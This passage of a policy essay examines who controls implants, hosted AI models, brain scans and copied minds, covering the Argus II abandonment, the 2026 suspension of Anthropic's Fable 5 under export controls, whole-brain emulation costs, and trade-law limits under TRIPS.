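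The exemption for video games comes closest to covering hosted software. It applies once the owner has announced that the server is closing for good, or has left it off for six months. A player may then get past the dead login check. But if part of the game ran on the server, the player never had a copy of that part to restore, and only a library, archive or museum that has a copy of the server's code may rebuild it.

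### A heart device with secret code

Karen Sandler, an American lawyer, has a heart condition that could kill her without warning. Since 2008 she has had an implanted defibrillator, which shocks the heart back into rhythm. She wanted to know whether its software was sound, so she called three major manufacturers, offered to sign a non-disclosure agreement and filed a freedom of information request. MassDevice's *Medical device security* reports that none of this worked, and that Medtronic, which made her device, kept its code secret.

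While Sandler was pregnant, her defibrillator treated harmless palpitations as a dangerous rhythm and gave her unnecessary shocks. Few people with defibrillators are pregnant, and she told Superuser that even together they would not have enough money to make a manufacturer consider their case. Locked-in customers of a large company may still get good service if there are many of them, but a small group has little influence even over a financially sound company.

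In 2015 Sandler and three other researchers, with help from the Harvard Cyberlaw Clinic (2015), asked for an exemption from section 1201 so that they could study implants. The Librarian granted one for patients that year, though at first it covered only data that a device was already transmitting. In 2017 Sandler still had no access to her defibrillator's code, as she wrote on the website of the Software Freedom Conservancy, the charity she runs. The courts also offer patients limited help, because the US Supreme Court ruled in *Riegel v. Medtronic* in 2008 that people generally cannot sue under state law over the safety of a device that has passed the FDA's strictest review.

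Manufacturers can reasonably worry that publishing their code would help attackers or lead patients to make dangerous changes. But secrecy did not keep the devices safe. In 2008, researchers showed that they could take control of a common defibrillator by radio. Even with the code, Sandler might not have been able to fix the fault herself, since that would have taken engineers, tests and a way to load the fix, but outside experts could at least have looked for the cause.

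### When Second Sight ran out of money

Sandler's defibrillator kept working because its maker stayed in business. Users of the Argus II, a retinal implant from the Californian company Second Sight, were less fortunate. The device sent pictures from a small camera to 60 electrodes on the retina, giving people blinded by retinitis pigmentosa, an inherited disease, a crude sense of light and dark. One user could make out the stripes of a crosswalk again.

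Second Sight hoped to reach 2,000 patients with its implants within five years of approval but had reached only about 350 after nearly a decade, according to Powell and Zhou (2026) in *Brain-computer interface commercialization*. American public insurance agreed to pay $150,000 for the device, and the operation and training cost another $350,000. The company raised nearly $300 million in investment and grants, or roughly $860,000 for each patient, and earned about $32 million from the implants.

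Second Sight stopped making the Argus II, its retinal implant, in 2019, laid off most of its staff in March and April 2020, and paused technical support that year. Fierce Biotech reported in 2022, citing an investigation by the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, that repairs and upgrades were no longer available. Barbara Campbell, a user, was changing trains in New York when she heard a few beeps and her implant shut down, according to an extract from the investigation published by Science Friday. Without the company's engineers, users whose implants fail have little chance of a repair, and removing the implant requires another operation.

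In 2022 Second Sight merged with a company developing implants that release weight-loss drugs. That company's shareholders received 77 percent of the new business, Vivani, and weight loss became its main focus. Second Sight's technology went into a subsidiary, Cortigent, which had seven employees at the end of 2024. MedTech Dive reports that the company has acknowledged that the layoffs made it harder to support existing users.

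Cortigent may change owners again. *Orion Cortical Implant Finds Yet Another Home* (Koff, 2026) describes a plan, announced in August 2026, to merge it with ClearOne, a conferencing-equipment company that had already sold its business and had $220,000 in cash at the end of 2025. The merged company would raise $10 million to $15 million to develop Orion, a newer implant that stimulates the brain. There is substantial doubt about whether either company can survive without new money. Investors have kept funding the technology because it might one day make a profit, but supporting the 350 existing users brings in almost nothing.

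Few people may still depend on the Argus II. According to Bionic Vision (2025), a research news feed, Jonathan Shirian, Alex Yuan and Aleksandra Rachitskaya followed 13 users at the Cleveland Clinic and found that none still used it, although nearly half would choose it again. Loss of support may not be the main reason they stopped, since the vision it gave was crude and took long practice to use.

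Second Sight lost money even though it had the only approved retinal implant in the United States and insurers paid well for it. Its failure had little to do with high prices or aggressive use of patents. Forcing it to license its patents would probably have helped nobody, because no rival would have built a production line for 350 people. The case resembles Glybera and the other abandoned gene therapies in this respect, except that Second Sight's patients already had the product in their bodies.

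In interviews for *How physician relationships with neurotechnology companies impact clinical practice*, six physicians who work with nerve and brain implants, 46 percent of those interviewed, described trouble when a device company lost staff, closed or ended support. *Proceedings of the 12th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* reports that Michael Okun's research group reviewed 734 articles and found only seven relevant to the abandonment of such devices. The group now counts a device as abandoned when a company fails to provide reasonable medical, technical or financial support before the end of the device's labelled lifetime. This definition does not by itself make companies liable, but a regulator could write a similar one into the conditions of approval.

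### Hosted AI models in 2026

Nearly all of the strongest AI models are hosted software, so the company that runs one can choose who can use it and end the service immediately. Two events in 2026 showed how quickly access can change.

In April the American company Anthropic decided not to release a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave about 50 organisations access so they could repair their own programs first. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, when the company invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries. Anthropic also predicted that hundreds of thousands of organisations would need such tools, so the roughly 200 it had chosen were at most about one in a thousand of them.

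Anthropic had a serious reason for this, and security experts might well have made a similar choice. But a hospital outside the programme could not buy access or appeal to a public body. McMahon notes that a patent owner may set conditions that nobody outside the company reviews, and Anthropic was able to do the same without a patent.

The second interruption came from the US government. Anthropic had just released two newer models, Fable 5 for the general public and the more powerful Mythos 5 for selected users. On 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic under export control law to suspend access for every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic cut off all customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), presumably because it had no quick way to check each user's nationality.

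Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, had set his computer to send Fable 5 a greeting every minute. The model last replied at 9:57 p.m. Washington time and was unavailable about a minute later, less than five hours after the order arrived. 9to5Mac reported that sessions already running ended with an error. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

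The government cited national security, and Anthropic understood the concern to be a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models but said this order had not come through a transparent legal process. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. The models had been unavailable for almost 19 days.

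For most customers this was an inconvenience, because they could switch fairly easily to Anthropic's other models, which stayed online, or to similar ones from rival companies. But some users become attached to one model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with a newer model in August 2025, so many people objected that the company brought GPT-4o back for paying users within days.

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned, so that anyone can download it. The developer cannot switch off a downloaded copy, which keeps working even after a government order or the developer's bankruptcy. In November 2026, Willison was running one such model, Qwen 3.8 from the Chinese company Alibaba, on his laptop. A government can forbid people to use a downloaded model, but to enforce the ban it would have to find the copies one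 by one.

Open-weight models also have disadvantages. They are usually some months behind the strongest hosted models, the largest need expensive computers, and users have to manage their own updates. Publishing weights is permanent, which protects users but also means that nobody can recall a dangerous model. Anthropic could limit Mythos Preview to organisations it trusted only because it had not released the weights. A law requiring companies to publish weights would permanently remove that option, which is easier to justify for software that runs an implant than for software that is good at breaking into computers.

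### Treatments that people need to stay alive

With drugs, most of the harm came from waiting for a treatment to become affordable. In the software cases, patients could also lose a treatment after starting it. The harm would depend largely on what the patient already has when the supplier stops.

A one-time gene therapy with a lasting effect would resemble a downloaded model, since nobody could take it back. A yearly injection would be less secure, but a health ministry could stockpile enough to last while it looked for another maker. If a treatment relied on a company's server to set each dose, patients would have to manage without the server from the day it closed, even if they had a year's supply of the drug at home.

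Design choices that look minor during development can therefore matter a lot later. ER-100 uses doxycycline to switch on its genes, and many companies make doxycycline cheaply. If a developer used its own patented drug as the switch, it could charge patients for as long as they needed the genes to work. If the developer then went bankrupt, patients might have no way to turn on the genes in their cells.

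A treatment with more users would probably be rescued sooner. Fable 5, which Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, came back in under three weeks, while the 350 users of the Argus II have waited since 2020. The comparison is loose, since the AI models faced a legal order and Second Sight had run out of money. Still, a treatment that kept millions of people alive would be valuable to any buyer and hard for a government to ignore. Nearly every new therapy starts with only a few hundred users, and at that stage it would have neither protection.

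A country whose patients relied on a treatment run from servers abroad would have to trust the foreign government as well as the company. The American order of June 2026 was aimed at foreign nationals, and foreign health ministries had no say in it. GNU and Linux took nine years, so writing a substitute after access had ended would take too long, and the work would have to start while the original was still running. These problems would be worse for a copied mind, which would need its host's computers to think at all.

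## Finding out who would control a copied mind

Whoever hosts a copied mind would be one of several parties with power over it. Before a copy could run, someone would have to preserve a brain, scan it and turn the scan into a working model. A different company might do each of these jobs and set its own conditions.

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of the University of Oxford set out most of these steps in *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008). At the time, the only complete wiring map of a nervous system was of a worm with 302 neurons. They thought human emulation might be possible before the middle of this century if modelling the electrical behaviour of neurons was enough. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues found in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that the main techniques had improved a great deal since 2008, but that fewer than 500 people worldwide were working directly on brain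 emulation.

| Step | Furthest point by late 2026 | Who could control it |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve the brain | A pig's brain with its fine wiring apparently intact | The organisation that stores it |
| Scan it | Complete maps of worms and fruit flies, and tiny pieces of mouse and human brain | Owners of the scanning methods, and whoever holds the data |
| Build a model | Simplified fly models that produce a few behaviours | The company that writes and adjusts the model |
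| Run it | A human-sized simulation with guessed wiring, at 1/120 of normal speed | The owner of the computers |

### Preserving the brain

Scanning a brain in enough detail destroys it. Technicians fix the dead brain with chemicals and cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick. Methods that leave a living person unharmed, such as MRI, cannot pick out single neurons. Anyone who hopes to be copied would therefore have to die first and leave their brain with someone who will store it until the technology exists, if it ever does.

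A few organisations offer to preserve bodies or brains. Alcor, a non-profit in Arizona, has kept frozen bodies and heads since the 1970s. In 2018 a team led by Robert McIntyre won a prize for preserving a pig's brain by fixing it chemically before cooling it. His start-up, Nectome, took refundable $10,000 deposits from people who wanted their own brains preserved this way. Nobody has shown that a preserved human brain still holds a person's memories in a form a scanner could recover.

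Alcor's members donate their bodies to it under the American law on anatomical gifts, which also governs organ donation. When Orville Richardson, a member in Iowa, died in 2009, his brother and sister buried him instead. An appeals court ruled the next year that they had to help Alcor get the body back. The law helped the storage organisation enforce the donation against the family, but it protects donors much less well against the organisation. In the 1970s a Californian cryonics society ran short of money and let bodies in its care thaw.

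### Scanning it

The first map of the worm's nervous system cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, while recent maps of small animals have cost about $100 per neuron. In September 2026 Google and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's Janelia campus published the complete wiring of a male fruit fly's central nervous system, with more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) calls it the largest brain map to date by number of neurons and says the human brain remains out of reach. The biggest human sample mapped in comparable detail is about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain. By 2025, researchers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

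In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Maximilian Schons, who led the 2025 report, cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that mapping a mouse brain would take $7 billion to $21 billion just for people to check the tracing of neurons. He now thinks $100 million might pay for the whole map, partly because of expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue until the connections are visible under an ordinary light microscope, and PATHFINDER, a Google program that cuts the checking by a factor of about 80.

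| Brain | Neurons | Estimated cost of a wiring map | Computers for a simple model | First convincing model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Low hundreds of thousands of dollars | One gaming computer | Within three to eight years |
| Mouse | 70 million | $100 million or more for the first, tens of millions for later ones | About 20 graphics processors (GPUs) | 2030s, for about $1 billion |
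| Human | 86 billion | About $100 billion for the first, tens of billions for later ones | About 20,000 GPUs | Late 2040s, for tens of billions |

The figures for humans are very rough. Schons says his human model could cost ten times as much and arrive 20 to 50 years later. His two human cost figures are consistent only if mapping becomes much cheaper. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* is similarly vague, describing a human emulation as "likely a few decades away".

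Every customer would need a separate scan, so at these prices production costs would exclude almost everybody regardless of patents, as they do with gene therapies. Schons calculates that a human map would have to cost about a cent per neuron before a project became realistic. Even then, one map would cost $860 million.

Today's patents are unlikely to matter by the time anyone can copy a human mind. Researchers first reported expansion microscopy in 2015, and American law gives inventors a year after publication to file, so a patent on the basic method should expire by about 2036. But improvements will bring new patents, and the company that makes a human scan affordable will probably own some. It could also keep its tracing software secret, since a rival could not reconstruct the program from a published map.

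The data may be harder to own than the methods. US copyright does not cover facts, and in *Meshwerks v. Toyota* (2008) a federal appeals court refused to protect digital models of cars because they copied the cars too faithfully to be original. If courts applied the same reasoning to an accurate brain scan, it would have little or no copyright protection. The European Union gives the maker of a database 15 years of protection against large-scale copying. Elsewhere, the file's holder would have to rely mainly on contracts and secrecy.

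Scientists have so far tended to publish their brain maps and set the terms of use themselves. FlyWire, the project behind the first complete map of an adult fly's brain, requires separate permission for commercial use. HHMI Janelia's *Release notes* permit any use of the male fly map, including commercial use, as long as the user gives credit.

*Released datasets and visualizations in Neuroglancer* lists equally open terms for the human sample. The tissue came from a woman who had surgery for epilepsy, but the scientists chose the licence. The patient probably would not have owned the tissue. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), the California Supreme Court held that a leukaemia patient did not own the cells his doctor had removed and used to develop a patented cell line. It also held that the doctor should have told him about the commercial plans.

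A whole brain might reveal its donor's thoughts, though a cubic millimetre of cortex does not. After the release of the male fly map, people posted videos of simulated flies playing video games, and others launched cryptocurrencies. Mineault (2026) points out in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that the wiring contributed little to many of these stunts, but they still show how quickly strangers will use a brain map once they can download it. If someone published or leaked the scan of a person, neither the family nor the company could withdraw it.

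Storage costs would also give a company a strong reason to delete a person's brain scan once the model built from it worked. Because scanning destroys the brain, nothing would then remain from which to build a better copy. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human scan would fill 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes, and that the best compression might shrink it by a factor of 128. At about $1 per terabyte per month, roughly the cheapest cloud price, the compressed scan would still cost around $200 million a year to keep. The finished model would need only 1,000 to 3,000 terabytes, thousands of times less.

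### Turning the scan into a model

A wiring map is not enough to build a working model because it gives the number of connections between neurons but not the exact strength or delay of each, or how readily each neuron fires. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which produces the same outputs as a brain by whatever means, from an emulation, which produces them through the same internal causes. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. If asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it would probably give a made-up answer. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

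The best-known fly model, by Philip Shiu and colleagues, is very simple. Each model neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold, and all the neurons have the same settings. The researchers calculated the strength of each connection by multiplying its number of contacts in the map by a single number, which they adjusted by trial and error. When they activated the sugar-detecting neurons in the model, the feeding neurons responded much as they do in a real fly.

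In March 2026 the American start-up Eon Systems connected this model to a simulated body, which walked towards virtual food, stopped to clean its antennae and ate. Andregg's *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026) claimed 91 percent accuracy in behaviour and called the result "a real uploaded animal", but acknowledged that the fly could not form long-term memories. Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gave a more modest account. The brain model steers the body through a few neurons, but separate programs trained to imitate real flies move the legs. The fly's vision has almost no effect on its behaviour, and the team chose by hand how strongly some signals affect the body.

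Mineault says nobody has uploaded a fly, and he is right if "uploaded" means copying one particular animal, with its habits and memories. Eon's fly shows that wiring alone can reproduce some of the links between sensing and acting, but it is much closer to a simulation than to an emulation. This should worry a consumer regulator, because a company has already used the word "uploaded" for a model that cannot learn, and a customer who bought a copy of their own mind would be dead by the time anybody could check it.

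Schons expects the first human models to combine measurements from many brains rather than represent one person. A model of one person would need more information than a wiring map supplies. The company building it would probably fill the gaps with averages or guesses, so some of the copy's character would come from the company. Andregg lists being "editable" among the advantages of an upload, and whoever controlled the model would also control the editing.

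A company could claim copyright in the program that runs the brain and in any creative choices in the model. If courts followed the *Meshwerks* case, the company's claim to the model would be weakest where the model copied the brain most faithfully. But the company could keep the model's settings secret, as AI companies do, and no rival could run the same person.

### Running it

In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 GPUs, the chips that also run AI models. Simulating five minutes of brain activity took roughly ten hours. The researchers estimated the wiring from a coarse MRI scan of one of their own brains and gave each neuron about 600 connections, a tenth to a fifth of the real number. The simulation showed that a network of that size can run, but it was not a copy of the researcher's brain.

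Schons's figure of 20,000 GPUs is based on better hardware than the Fudan team had, but it gives an idea of the cost. If each GPU rented for $2 an hour, the simplest human-scale model would cost about $350 million a year to run. Even if rental prices halved every two years, the annual cost would take about 27 years to fall to $35,000. The first copies would therefore have to run in a few very large data centres.

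Public bodies could also own those centres. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes a detailed model of the whole mouse cortex on Fugaku, a supercomputer that belongs to a Japanese public research institute. A health ministry that wanted copies to be available to patients could pay for time on such a machine, but it would have to keep paying for as long as the copies ran.

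### What the copy would be in law

No country's law recognises a computer program as a person. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against recognising artificial intelligence as a person, and these laws would probably apply to a copied mind. Under present law, a copy would be property or a paid service, and its treatment would depend on copyright and on a contract it could not enforce.

In *The Right to be Uploaded*, Muzyka (2013) considers what legal status a copied mind could have. If a copy were only property, its owner could pause, alter, rewind or erase it, or build it into an entertainment product. The law could instead treat it like human remains, which relatives keep but may not desecrate. It could also protect copies from cruelty without making them persons, as it does for livestock, or recognise them as full legal persons. Muzyka expects the rich to push for full recognition, because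 people who can afford to be copied can also afford good lawyers.

The best-known legal account of a copy without rights uses a television comedy, *Upload*, in which a company called Horizen hosts the minds of the dead. In JURIST's *Law, Artificial Intelligence, And Science Fiction* (2021), the American law scholars João Marinotti and Asaf Lubin argue that existing law would allow much of what happens in the programme. Customers accept Horizen's terms while dying. Living relatives then pay the bills and can freeze, change or delete the copy. Horizen owns whatever the copy creates.

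The US Copyright Office registers only works by human beings, so an American company could not claim copyright in a novel written by a copied mind, and anyone who obtained the text could print it. Marinotti and Lubin note, however, that a Chinese court gave Tencent copyright in articles written by its AI program. In either country, the company would hold the only manuscript, so it might not need copyright to profit from the novel.

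Marinotti and Lubin also argue that the contract would survive in court. California courts refuse to enforce a take-it-or-leave-it contract only if its terms are both forced on the weaker party and too harsh, and Marinotti and Lubin doubt that judges would count harm to a copy. But California courts judge a contract by the circumstances when it was signed, and the customer was still a living person then. A court could therefore strike out the terms as unfair to the customer without deciding the copy's legal status. Finding somebody with the right to sue would be a more serious obstacle.

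Valtteri Kauppi's master's thesis on Finnish law, *The Use of “Uploaded Mind” Personality Constructs for Declarations of Intent* (2021), examines whether a copy of a living person could make agreements while the original was unavailable. He concludes that it could, except where the law demands a handwritten signature or witnesses, as it does for a will. He compares the copy to a vending machine, whose owner agrees in advance to sell to anyone who puts in the right coins. The original would have to honour the copy's decisions, even after changing their mind, because the copy could not be liable for anything.

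Kauppi wants the law to treat a copy as an "interactive document". He opposes human rights for copies, even those with human-like experience, because he thinks extending these rights to something anyone can duplicate would weaken them for living people. This may be a good reason to deny a copy the vote, since its owner could make a thousand more, but it is a poor reason to allow cruelty, because a law against tormenting copies would take nothing away from human beings. Treating copies like livestock, a comparison Muzyka makes, would meet Kauppi's objection and still protect a copy that could suffer.

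The known scanning methods also undermine Kauppi's main case, because they kill the original or require a brain that is already dead, and a representative's power to act for someone normally ends at that person's death. His reasoning fits digital replicas of living people better.

Proof that a copied mind was conscious would not change its legal status until a legislature or court acted, though it would make a law against cruelty much more urgent. Companies are legal persons although they feel nothing. In 2022 New York's highest court refused to recognise Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo, as a person, although nobody disputed her intelligence.

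Whether the copy is the same person as the original matters more for money. Muzyka points out that if the law treated them as the same person, there would be no inheritance, because the copy would keep the original's fortune and debts. If it didn't, the copy could own nothing unless it became a person in its own right. He suggests treating the copy as an adult descendant, with its own responsibilities and without the original's copyrights or company board seat. This rule would also be easier to apply if a host ran two copies of the same person, since both could not be the sole owner of one estate.

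### What digital replicas show

Companies already sell the cheaper product in Zanichelli and colleagues' diary example. In 2020 Microsoft received an American patent on making a chatbot that imitates a person, living or dead, from their messages, letters, images and voice recordings. At the end of 2025 Meta received one on a language model that could keep a user's social media account active while they were away or after they died. Microsoft and Meta have both said they have no plans to sell such a product.

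These patents would give Microsoft and Meta very little power over a copied mind. They cover imitation based on a person's writing and recordings, not on a brain, and they should expire around 2037 and 2043. They also don't give either company permission to imitate anybody. That would have to come from the person, the heirs or the law. Whoever holds a person's messages and recordings has more practical control, and for many people that is a handful of large technology companies.

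Replica services have already run into trouble with their suppliers and their finances. Jason Rohrer, an American programmer, ran Project December, a service that one customer used to imitate his dead fiancée. It relied on a model hosted by OpenAI, which cut off Rohrer's access in 2021 when he rejected its conditions on monitoring and filtering conversations. He moved the service to another model. StoryFile, which records people's answers so that relatives can question them on video after their death, filed for bankruptcy protection in 2024. It said it was setting up a system that would let families obtain their recordings if it closed. A family can watch a saved recording on any computer, but a saved brain model would be useless without the program and a data centre to run it.

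Laws on the use of a person's likeness give some people a say over digital replicas. In California, heirs can object to an unauthorised digital replica of a dead person in a film or recording for 70 years after the death, but only if the person's likeness had commercial value when they died, so the law protects actors much better than most people. A 2024 California law voids a contract clause that lets a company use a digital replica in place of a person's own work if the clause does not describe the uses in reasonable detail and the person had no lawyer or union to negotiate it. A legislature could extend this rule to anyone signing away a brain scan.

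Privacy laws on neural data are of limited help in deciding who would control a copied mind. California and Colorado added neural data to their lists of sensitive information in 2024, but both define it as information from measuring the activity of the nervous system. A wiring map records structure, and it is made after the person has died. Kauppi names the European Union's data protection regulation, the GDPR, as the only law that directly covers a digital copy of a person. The GDPR does not apply to the dead either, although member countries may make their own rules, and Denmark protects personal data for ten years after death.

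Chile has enforced such rights for living people. It amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information it yields, and two years later its Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete the brain data of Guido Girardi, a former senator who had used its headset. In November 2025 the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for science and culture, adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology, under which governments should protect mental privacy and require informed consent. A country now writing its own law could easily close the largest gap by covering brain structure as well as activity and by extending the protection beyond death.

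### When the host raises its fee or goes bankrupt

Suppose a woman called Maria arranges for a company to scan her brain after her death and host the copy for $12,000 a year. She leaves $300,000 for this, which will pay the fee indefinitely at a return of 4 percent after inflation.

An ordinary trust needs a beneficiary who can enforce it, and a copy is not a legal person, so Maria's daughter Ana holds the money and signs the contract. Every American state lets an owner leave money in trust for a pet and name someone to enforce it. Until a legislature allows something similar for copies, Maria's copy will depend on Ana's goodwill as much as on the company's.

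After five years, the company doubles its fee. The fund will now run out in less than 18 years. Ana can ask the company to run the copy at half speed, which should need about half the computing. The copy will experience six months for every year that passes outside. She can move the copy to another host only if the contract entitles her to the model in a form that host can run. Without that clause, the company can keep raising the fee until the fund is empty.

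Next, the company changes its terms so that it may use the copy to test its other products. In the European Union, a consumer can challenge a term that lets a company change the contract without a valid reason stated in it. In many other places, Ana could only cancel. That would end the copy, and the company knows she is unlikely to do it.

Finally, the company goes bankrupt. American bankruptcy law lets a customer keep using licensed software, but it does not make the failed company keep its servers running, and Ana has no copy of the program. The company's creditors will want to sell whatever has value. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, a non-profit led by its founder bought the business and the data of about 15 million customers for $305 million. A buyer might likewise take over the company that hosts Maria and keep her copy running, or might want only its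 scanning technology. If the company has just a few hundred copies, they are more likely to lose support, as Second Sight's retinal implants did.

A host could pause a copy and restart it years later, which is an advantage over an implant. At today's prices, storing the model's one to three petabytes would cost $12,000 to $36,000 a year, compared with about $350 million to run it. A government could therefore require every host to deposit the current model and the program that runs it with an independent archive, and to pay for storage in advance. If the company hosting Maria's copy then failed, the copy would stop, but Ana would not have to find another host before the servers shut down.

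## Reading trade agreements for what a government may do

A government has to check what it has promised other countries before it makes hosts deposit copied minds in an archive, caps the price of an ageing treatment, or lets a local company copy the treatment. The best order is from the widest promises to the narrowest. TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on patents, copyright and related rights, comes first because it binds nearly every country. The country's own trade and investment agreements come next, then any tariff deal or threat from a stronger trading partner. The last thing to check is whether another government might complain about a measure that breaks no rule.

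A ministry that plans to import generic medicines has to read the exporting country's trade commitments as well as its own. India has long resisted demands for data exclusivity in trade talks, which helps countries that buy its medicines.

### What TRIPS requires and what it leaves open

The TRIPS text published by the WTO requires members to offer patents "in all fields of technology" for at least 20 years from filing. Members may not treat an invention worse because its inventor works abroad or because the owner imports the product instead of making it locally. A parliament therefore can't refuse patents on treatments for ageing simply because it considers them too important. India could refuse patents on medicines until 2005 only because TRIPS gave developing countries extra time to comply.

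Members may refuse patents on methods of diagnosis, therapy and surgery, as Europe does. They may also refuse a patent if they need to keep an invention off the market to protect morality, public order, or life and health. A government can't use this second exception to get around the patent on a life-saving drug, because it covers only inventions that the government wants nobody to sell. A legislature that found the sale of conscious copies intolerable could use it, and so could fill the gap McMahon found in European law. It would need a moral reason for refusing the patent beyond the fact that its own law forbids the sale.

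Under TRIPS, an invention must be new, involve an inventive step and be capable of industrial use to qualify for a patent, but the agreement leaves countries to define these tests. India does so in Section 3(d) of its Patents Act, which bars patents on mere new uses of a known substance, and on new forms of one unless they work better. Novartis argued in court that the section breached TRIPS. The Madras High Court declined to decide that question in 2007, and in 2013 India's Supreme Court refused the company a patent on a new form of its cancer drug Glivec. Section 3(d) would probably also stop a company that showed an old blood-pressure pill slowed ageing from patenting that use in India.

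TRIPS also permits limited exceptions to a patent. In 2000, after a challenge by the European Union, a WTO panel ruled that Canada could let generic makers produce a patented drug to apply for approval, but could not let them stockpile it for sale after the patent expired. An exception of the first kind let Indian companies get approval for semaglutide before Novo Nordisk's patent ended. Members may also issue compulsory licences, on conditions that the next section sets out, and may act against abusive licence terms, such as a clause that stops a licensee from challenging the patent.

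The TRIPS rule on trial data is vaguer. When a regulator requires unpublished test results before approving a drug with a new chemical ingredient, and those results took considerable effort to produce, the government must protect them against "unfair commercial use". TRIPS does not specify how long. The United States has argued that real protection requires a period of exclusivity. India and many other developing countries reply that a regulator makes no commercial use of the data when it relies on them to approve a copy. The United States brought a case against Argentina partly over this and settled it in 2002 without a ruling. A country bound only by TRIPS can therefore approve copies using the first maker's trials, at some legal risk. The rule covers chemical entities, so a gene therapy carried by a virus may fall outside it.

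TRIPS requires members to protect software by copyright as a literary work, generally for at least 50 years, and to protect trade secrets. It has no provision for compulsory licensing of trade secrets like the one it has for patents. TRIPS barely covers hosting, which is a service, so a government that wanted to regulate the hosts of copied minds would also have to check its commitments under the WTO's separate agreement on services.

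### Extra time for the poorest countries

The countries that the United Nations classes as least developed have the most freedom. They need not grant or enforce drug patents, or protect trial data for medicines, until 1 January 2033, according to UNAIDS (2015), the UN programme on HIV and AIDS. A later decision, the WTO's *Extension of the Transition Period Under Article 66.1* (2021), frees them from almost all of TRIPS until 1 July 2034, including the rules on software and trade secrets. Their main remaining duty is not to discriminate between their own citizens and foreigners, or between foreigners from different countries.

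A country loses this freedom when it leaves the group. The UN had scheduled Bangladesh, Laos and Nepal to leave in November 2026, although Bangladeshi business groups had asked for a delay. Bangladesh's status also matters to other countries because it has a large industry that copies patented drugs. IISD's *World Trade Organization 14th Ministerial Conference Outcomes* reports that WTO ministers failed in March 2026 to agree on longer special treatment for countries that leave.

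An ageing treatment approved in the late 2030s would arrive after both exemptions had ended. Members have extended the exemptions before (the drug exemption originally ran only to 2016), but a ministry shouldn't plan on another extension. It should also check national law, because a country that already grants drug patents gets no benefit from the drug exemption until it changes that law.

### The Doha Declaration

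By 2001 the South African lawsuit had made many governments fear that using the freedoms in TRIPS would bring retaliation. At a conference in Doha that November, all WTO members adopted the *Declaration on the TRIPS Agreement and Public Health* (2001). They agreed that TRIPS "does not and should not prevent" measures to protect public health. Each member may choose its own grounds for a compulsory licence, decide what counts as a national emergency, and set its own rules on parallel imports.

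A government could issue a compulsory licence for a treatment for ageing by relying on its freedom to choose the grounds. It would not need to show that ageing, a slow and universal process, is an emergency. The declaration also carries legal weight, since in 2018 a WTO panel treated part of it as an agreed interpretation of TRIPS in a dispute about Australia's plain tobacco packaging. The declaration would be much harder to apply to a copied mind, because keeping a dead person's emulation running is not obviously a health measure.

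### Terms that go beyond TRIPS

Many countries have since made "TRIPS-plus" promises, which go beyond what TRIPS requires, usually to the United States or the European Union. If a WTO member gives companies from one country an advantage in patent protection, TRIPS obliges it to give companies from every WTO country the same advantage, with no exception for later free trade agreements. If a country promises longer patents in a deal with the United States, a Swiss or Chinese company gets them as well.

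| Term | Example | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Longer patents | European Union and Canada, applied from 2017 | Up to two more years for a new drug in Canada |
| Data exclusivity | CAFTA-DR, between the United States, five Central American countries and the Dominican Republic | At least five years without copies that rely on the first maker's trials |
| Approval tied to patents | United States and South Korea, in force from 2012 | The regulator may have to hold back a copy during a patent dispute |
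| Investor lawsuits | NAFTA, between the United States, Canada and Mexico, 1994 to 2020 | A foreign company can claim damages from the government before arbitrators |
| Ban on demanding source code | CPTPP, a trade agreement among Pacific countries that Britain has also joined | A government may not make access to the code a condition of sale |

A longer patent delays the sale of copies. If India had promised extensions of up to five years, as the United States allows, the semaglutide copies that went on sale in March 2026 might not have gone on sale until 2031.

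Data exclusivity can block copies even where there is no patent. Under CAFTA-DR, the five years of exclusivity run from approval in the country concerned, and a government may give the company up to five years after its first foreign approval to apply. Suppose a company wins American approval for an ageing pill in 2035 and applies in Guatemala only in 2040. If Guatemala approves it that year, copies that rely on the company's trials may have to wait until 2045. Between 2035 and 2040, Guatemalans may have neither the original nor a copy.

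When a regulator must consider patents before it approves a copy of a drug, a weak patent can keep the copy off the market until a court rules on it. South Korea introduced such a system in 2015, and a patent owner who sues there can ask the regulator to stop sales of the copy for nine months. The European Union does not allow this in its own market. If an ageing treatment has several patents of uneven quality, as gene therapies tend to, a ministry would want the regulator to judge safety and leave patents to the courts.

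Governments can weaken these terms through negotiation. In 2007 Democrats in the US Congress made the Bush administration change its agreements with Peru, Colombia and Panama so that drug patent extensions and the link between drug approval and patents became optional. The United States, Canada and Mexico dropped ten years of exclusivity for biologics from their new agreement in 2019. After the United States left the Pacific agreement that became the CPTPP, the remaining countries suspended most of the drug terms it had asked for.

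### Eli Lilly v. Canada

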